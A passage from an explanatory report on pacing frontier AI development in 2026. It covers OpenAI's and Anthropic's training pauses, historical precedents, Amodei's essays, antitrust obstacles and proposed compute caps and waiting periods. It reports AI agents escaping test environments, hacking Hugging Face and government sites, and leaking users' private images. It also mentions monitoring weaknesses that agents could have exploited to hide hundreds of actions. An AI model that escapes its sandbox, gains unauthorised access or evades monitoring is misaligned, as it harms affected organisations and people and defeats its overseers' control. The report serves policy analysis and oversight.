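| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | July accident |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted 28 August | July accident and Critical finding |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, resuming in stages | Critical finding |
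| Astra's release | Released 3 September, original date unknown | Mostly Critical finding |
| Training of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | September escape |

### The accident and the Critical finding

OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had made the work more urgent. That denial is hard to accept for the two-week training pause, which began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems.

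The statement is more believable for the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards during Astra's development even if no agent had left a test environment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives that requirement as the reason for slowing development. A written commitment therefore slowed a leading company's work on its best model for at least some weeks during a close race.

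The accident probably led OpenAI to do the security work sooner and apply it to more models. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had rated Sol below Critical, so the Astra finding alone wouldn't explain why the rule covers Sol. For Astra, OpenAI also added monitoring of all other use with tools.

The two causes may also be connected. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts argued soon after the attack that it showed OpenAI's models were already Critical. After hundreds of agents had broken into a real company, OpenAI would have found it awkward to give a stronger model a lower rating.

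### How much time the frontier lost

We can't add up the dates in the table to get a total delay. The July stop affected only one stage of training, and OpenAI continued other research while it restricted Astra work in August. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. It would have spent some of that time on testing anyway, and it hasn't said when it had planned to release the model.

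The hold on the largest run matters most for the pace of development, because that run was for future versions of Astra. If the hold began when OpenAI discovered the attack, it lasted between five and six weeks. It might have delayed the next model by up to that long, but OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale, and what it learned may have saved time afterwards. A delay of a few weeks at one company seems a fair guess. The investigation cost little by comparison. Experts told Forlini that its computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

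Monitoring could slow progress more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use being monitored, which is a much narrower category than all training. As a rough upper limit, if all the chips used for research needed this extra computing, they would do 1/1.2, or 83%, as much research. In Greenblatt's formula, given earlier, software progress varies with research compute to the power 0.45, so progress would fall to about 92% of its former speed (0.83^0.45), a loss of about a month a year. If only half of the research compute needed monitoring, the loss would be about two weeks a year.

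Even at the lower figure, the time lost would exceed the combined length of both halts within two years. But OpenAI could reduce the overhead of monitoring, and it might recover some of the time by catching broken training runs earlier.

### Whether a rival slowed too

Anthropic also slowed down. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that for several weeks it paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, on its unreleased models. It also stopped outside hacking tests of those models and briefly stopped its own. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

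The pause followed Anthropic's own incidents, but OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to look for them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking-test runs, according to 北京商报, and found three cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside testing company had left internet access on by mistake. Then on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

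Some of the changes that news reports connected with these incidents had begun earlier. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. In April it also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. No public accident forced the freeze, but Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped during it, so it's unclear how much time the company lost.

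Neither company seems to have lost its place at the frontier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model at about the time it disclosed its pause. OpenAI released Astra a few days later and said it was better than Anthropic's best models. At the start of September, Nolan counted Anthropic as only the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, though Meta had also disclosed an incident in which one of its models hacked an outside system.

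Two of the main competitors slowed down, but each chose what to stop and when to resume. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* describes both companies as mostly "paying lip service" to the need for shared rules while their own development continued. That seems too harsh, given what they did stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

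### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

People often blame the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. One of the station's reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but well over 100,000 people temporarily left the area.

American utilities' orders for new reactors had already collapsed, from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than the utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates rose. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and ordered no more for about three decades.

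The accident did stop the licensing of plants close to completion, which had continued until then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, granted no new full-power operating licence until August 1980, about 17 months later. It then licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years, J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. New safety requirements meanwhile made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to build.

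The accident delayed plants that utilities were already building and probably made it harder for orders to recover, but it can't have caused the fall in orders, which began earlier. France, which had decided after the oil crisis to rely on nuclear power, kept building and connected about 40 reactors to its grid in the 1980s.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a special diet. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the trial, and in January 2000 it suspended the other human trials at the same institute.

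The death also exposed reporting failures in other trials. When the National Institutes of Health asked other researchers who used the same kind of virus about their trials, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The rules required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. The treatment did not cause all of the events, but regulators had been working with very incomplete information.

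The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died, but his death delayed the field by much less than that. Researchers worldwide kept starting roughly a hundred gene therapy trials a year. From 2002, several children developed leukaemia after a French trial had seemed to cure them of a severe immune disorder, and regulators halted more trials. Researchers also needed safer viruses for carrying genes into cells, and some of the most useful ones came in the years after Gelsinger's death. They would have needed all or much of that time even if he had lived.

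China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, long before the United States approved any. American regulators didn't lower their standards to catch up.

### Waymo's freeway halt

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Several of its cars had driven into a stretch that was closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. This was its second such pause of the year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

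Waymo kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Despite that record, a dangerous failure on freeways led to a restriction, but California didn't stop the whole service. Limiting a restriction to the place where a problem occurred is easier with roads than with AI models that can use the same hacking skill in many settings.

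An accident can also halt one company without halting its industry. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The accident contributed to the end of Cruise as a competitor, but Waymo continued to expand, so a measure of the field's pace based on its best company would hardly show the accident's effect.

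### When an accident slows a whole field

Victims make an accident harder to dismiss, especially when the public can learn their names. Gelsinger's death had that effect. Three Mile Island had no comparable victim, but people living near a reactor could imagine being harmed by a similar accident. Most people had no such reason to feel threatened by an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked it to release the details of the hack for others to study.

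Reuters reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that some of the incidents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Agents had also leaked private images from ChatGPT users. These harms were more personal than the theft of a dataset, but much less serious than a death.

A regulator can respond to alarm by halting work if companies need its permission to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could hold up every new plant, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. No agency played that role in OpenAI's halts. The company set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Condon reports that in September, after OpenAI's second halt began, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

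Outside testers had even less power. In October METR and Redwood reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. The testers had not verified the fixes, and training had resumed three weeks earlier.

Whether a halt at one company slows the field depends on how easily customers can switch to a competitor. Most American utilities had local monopolies, so they lost no customers to French reactors. Cruise's passengers could use Waymo, and businesses can switch AI models even more easily. The ease of switching mattered less than usual in August 2026, because Anthropic was also dealing with dangerous behaviour by its own models.

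These conditions don't explain why some slowdowns outlast the official halt. The nuclear regulator resumed licensing after 17 months, but utilities had little reason to order more reactors. Gene therapy had to wait for better technology as well as for regulators. In 2026, by contrast, AI companies' customers wanted better models, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and engineers could put new controls in place within weeks. An accident may produce lasting safeguards more readily than lasting restraint. The most durable results of OpenAI's accident have been monitoring and tighter network restrictions, which the company kept after training resumed.

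### Warnings that people explain away

A deeper problem with relying on accidents is that people can explain each one away. After the Hugging Face attack, the hacker and security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was obviously public relations first and an admission of fault second. People could also dismiss the attack as an odd laboratory mishap, because the agents had been running without their normal safeguards on a test that rewarded hacking. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

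Those facts explain the accident, but they don't make another one unlikely. Companies will keep testing models without safeguards, because otherwise they can't find out how dangerous the models are. The September escape also came after OpenAI had found causes for the first accident and announced remedies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that sceptics once said AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power. Companies then got it by ordinary means. Sceptics can keep changing what it would take to worry them, though they are sometimes right that a particular alarm is overblown.

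People inside the companies also explain warnings away, often for mundane reasons. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but the people handling the July outage didn't understand its importance. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. The staff were busy and most strange behaviour by a model turns out to be harmless, so both mistakes could happen without anyone hiding the truth.

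Dario Amodei says every AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident were its own. This is useful because a company that treats a rival's accident as somebody else's problem has no reason to search its own records. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents that two of the affected companies hadn't noticed, according to Beijing Business Today (北京商报). The National Institutes of Health also learned of more incidents when it asked about other gene therapy trials.

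But the institutes had reporting rules to enforce, while Amodei was asking his competitors to cooperate voluntarily. A company that searches thoroughly for incidents will probably find something embarrassing and may have to pause, while one that doesn't search can keep training and truthfully say it knows of none. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked in a letter for a more coordinated response.

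## The 2026 employees' letter and Anthropic's plan to slow down

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. The signatories ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They don't call on any company to slow down yet.

According to the employees, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier AI development at once.

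Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2026 letter sets no threshold or length for a pause, which probably helped it attract people who would never have signed the earlier one. More than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later reached 1,386. The signers include Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki; OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's cofounder Shane Legg; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the startup Safe Superintelligence.

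In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan report that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Senior staff at Google and Meta signed too, but their signatures aren't company endorsements.

The signatories want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow "a deadly race" if they are to survive. Sutskever warned that a badly designed scheme could make matters worse. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

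The letter is good evidence that senior people at rival companies want to be able to slow down. It leaves open when anyone should slow down, so people who disagree about that could all sign it.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's findings, published in November, tentatively support this claim.

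His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a swarm of more capable agents with the same flaws could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The earliest date in that forecast is March 2027, so it's too soon to know whether he is right.

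He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
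3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators matter for the other steps too, because they could tell a company's rivals whether it was keeping to an agreed limit.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step as well, while Hassabis said the details still needed work.

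### The November essay

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second part. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

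Most of the essay is about a law for companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the law's five elements. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

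The last two elements would limit speed directly. After training a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (essay quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

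Amodei also described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. Some of it had already happened, and some was still a promise.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work |
| Moving staff from capability teams to safety and security | Dozens moved, over 100 more moving |
| Delaying the next model's pretraining | In force, until January at the earliest |
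| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Promised, as an experiment |
| Limits agreed among companies in democracies | Proposed |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Proposed, though the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| A US law with the five elements | Proposed |

Anthropic would still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could drop them, as it dropped its 2023 promise to pause.

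The delay in pretraining, from November to January, has a more immediate effect. It is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

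Outsiders can't easily tell how much the six-week pretraining pause slows Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Even if the pause does delay pretraining, Anthropic could use the freed chips for reinforcement learning on other models.

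The staff moves are harder to dismiss as ordinary scheduling because they include several of Anthropic's most senior capability leads, and a company in a close race is unlikely to give up their work just for appearances. Anthropic has probably slowed itself down, but by less than six weeks if it has used the spare chips productively. The embedded evaluators could determine this by comparing the original training schedule with how Anthropic used the chips instead.

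### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Anthropic can delay its own model, but an agreement with its rivals to do the same might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

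Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so defendants can't argue that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

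The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is higher if each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can order a pause, because one company's failed test still holds back its rivals' products. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause believable would also be evidence in court of an illegal agreement.

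Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, six days after Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers argue a coordinated slowdown would give customers less for their money, but accept that each company may slow down by itself. Their evidence includes the other executives' replies to Amodei on the day his essay appeared and the employees' letter, which mentions the pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

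The case looks weak on those facts. Courts require proof of an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's essay is far from agreeing to terms with that rival. But customers were able to sue before the companies had announced any common limit, so the legal risk is real.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of competition law, could reduce the risk by issuing guidance on safety agreements. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the competition experts it consulted opposed an exemption for AI companies, while many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries restricting competition in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust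 Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, though, so it wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from such suits, but it has powerful opponents. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad one (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while they lobby for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In September, Amodei made a more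 modest request, that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. In June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, but the balance of power in Washington has shifted since then. Amodei calls for such a law in the November essay, though in September he had wanted companies to agree on limits with the government's help.

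### Who should set the limits

Critics of Amodei's plan often accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford staff to comply with complicated rules but a ten-person startup can't, so rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size would keep small competitors out. It adds that restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would force more customers to buy access from companies like Anthropic.

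The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would normally exempt a ten-person startup. In an earlier statement, Anthropic pointed out that startups are among its most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. Neither point applies to a mid-sized company that is close to the frontier and hopes to overtake Anthropic, and the rules could be a real barrier for such a company.

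Amodei's views on state laws and lawsuits are better evidence against the charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't be enough to shield companies from liability. A company looking for comfortable rules would normally want a single federal standard and protection from lawsuits.

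Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want him to set the terms. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published the September essay, and Karpf argues that each of the essay's proposals would benefit the company. Under them, the government would require competitors to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

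Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the law and the threat of large fines behind them. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as those employees, he argues, they aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

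The record of 2026 is mixed on this point. METR and Redwood exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but Anthropic kept key evidence out of METR's public report on the company's acceleration. The November essay partly answers Karpf by proposing that the law require evaluators and give official testers the power to block a model. It would still matter who paid the evaluators and where they worked next.

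Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, which people tend to treat as one thing. Companies build AI and decide whether to stop, while outside evaluators can examine it and give warnings but can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want every developer to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable if the company goes ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

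A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number and a way of stopping that someone has used or tested. For each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand and who decided. It would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building took 60 days and checking took 90, anyone could see that checks were falling behind.

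Anthropic's pretraining delay specifies a date and a number, but no outsider can block the training. In January, Anthropic will judge whether its own safety work is good enough for training to begin, and the evaluators can only object.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start by publishing their answers, which any company could do alone without slowing down. Contracts would then give an outsider the power to stop a project, and laws would make the arrangement permanent. To support this plan, they examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees in football and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But a list of safeguards that survived leaves out the single rules that never grew into lasting safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause also began as one company's rule, and the company weakened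 it under competitive pressure before any law made it binding.

### Whether Anthropic should do more alone

Other critics think Anthropic is asking too little of itself. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would total only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise awareness.

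Amodei answers that AI developed by others could be more dangerous. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with rough numbers, assuming an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic wins the race and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall chance that things go well is about 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it drops out.

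A faster race could easily cancel that seven-point advantage. If Anthropic's presence makes every developer hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven points whoever wins, Anthropic should drop out. The calculation also omits the possibility that a dramatic exit would persuade governments to act. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so the calculation can't settle whether Anthropic should drop out, but it does show that being more careful than one's rivals isn't enough to justify racing against them.

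Anthropic also has options between waiting 14 days and stopping altogether. It could adopt the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone and still sell the new model in the meantime, since the wait restricts only the model's use in capability research. But its research would slow while competitors went ahead. Anthropic's wait is probably shorter than 60 days in large part because it is acting alone, though Amodei may also want to try a short wait before a long one.

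## Rules that would limit the speed of development

Amodei's 60-day wait is one of several rules that could slow every frontier company at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that any rule that slows development must either cut an input, such as chips or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. Both researchers belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that published four options for such rules in August 2026.

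In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary pause, then either require companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research or limit which models companies may use for research. Their fourth option, a limit on risk itself, comes closest to the aim but requires somebody to measure the risk.

### A temporary pause

Under the first option, companies would stop improving their frontier models, including the ones they haven't released. A government could require them to use all their compute for serving customers, and an inspector would check that no chips were training models or running experiments. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order this now with almost no preparation. They see it as a stopgap until other rules allow training to resume.

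The order would have to define what stops. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a pause in frontier training runs from one that also covers small-scale capabilities research. A company that stops only the big runs can keep testing new methods on small models, then use all of them in its first run after the pause. The broader pause closes that loophole but is harder to check, because small experiments need few chips and a company could rent those elsewhere. Unlike a company pausing alone, which Irving says can define the pause to suit its own teams, a law would need one definition for everybody.

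In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder because developers would stop and then resume in a worse position. He is more open to pacing, but complained of it in mid-November that "no one knows what that means". Larsen and Dean published a fairly concrete answer the same week.

### Research compute caps

Under the August proposals, companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean would cap capability research directly, and their main estimate uses a cap of 15%. Before any cap, their example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for software that checks for misuse and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle.

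To show that it was keeping to a cap, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It would convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute. An outside auditor would check the results. A longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggests a report every two weeks that describes about 30 projects outside the capability category. The company would pick these at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

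Capability work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It also includes the computing that AI agents use when they help with such work, so the cap limits AI labour as well as experiments.

Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using chips outside the audited system and labelling capability research as something else. Neither requires a deliberate lie, since a researcher can sincerely consider a project safety work. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%.

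The August version addresses the labelling problem by having auditors check only that a company published all the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions. A company could still hide capability research there, but its rivals would get the results.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Capability work takes 66% of the example company's compute if we include the customer data it trains on, so the cap cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in the racing model, the company regains its original research compute after about 13 months. Under Gan's arrival formula, the cap lengthens an 18-month takeoff period by nine months. The delay in that formula never exceeds 13 months, however long the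 cap stays in force.

A fixed cap on compute would become more restrictive each year. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting compute spending on AI research to 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, or to zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports limiting the growth of compute instead. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes that better software can't keep speeding up AI research without more chips, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

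### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts the AI models used for research rather than the chips. The August proposals would make companies wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research, and Westover suggests six months. A freeze is a stricter version that bans companies from doing AI research with any model above a set level of capability.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), gives the most detailed design. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ends, the company could use that version only for safety testing and further training. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

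Amodei's rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The forum design compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small steps add up until they trigger a new wait.

An inspector has to know which model did each piece of research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, lists several ways to cheat. A company could run the new model on hidden chips or do the research with a rival's public model. It could also release the new model to customers, have it do research through the public service and bring the results back inside. The inspector therefore needs much the same record of chips and jobs as for a compute cap.

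*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the resulting delays. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, and the estimate in the first row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

| Rule | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
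| Wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated separately |

The later milestone is delayed by more than the length of the wait, because using an old model slows research more as progress speeds up. When models improve slowly, a two-month-old model is nearly as good at research as the newest one, but near the end of the takeoff period it might be several generations behind.

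The six-week delay slows progress by only days because researchers keep finding better methods while the run waits, and they can use them when it starts. The new model arrives late but is better than it would have been. The main lasting loss is the help it would have given the company's researchers during those six weeks. If they worked 5% more slowly without it (an invented figure), they would lose about two days of progress. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the overall delay.

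Lifland calls the stock of unused improvements a software overhang. It can cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and a thief could steal it in the meantime. His estimate weakens the case for Anthropic's pretraining delay as a way to slow frontier development, but not as a way to gain six weeks for security work on the delayed model.

The waiting-period estimates depend on how much AI contributes to research. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, denying researchers the newest model would slow them less than Lifland predicts. A compute cap would still limit their experiments. Tadepalli also favours limits on research compute.

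In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait or freeze has more lasting effects. According to Lifland and colleagues, one such effect is to delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

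### Safety cases and risk limits
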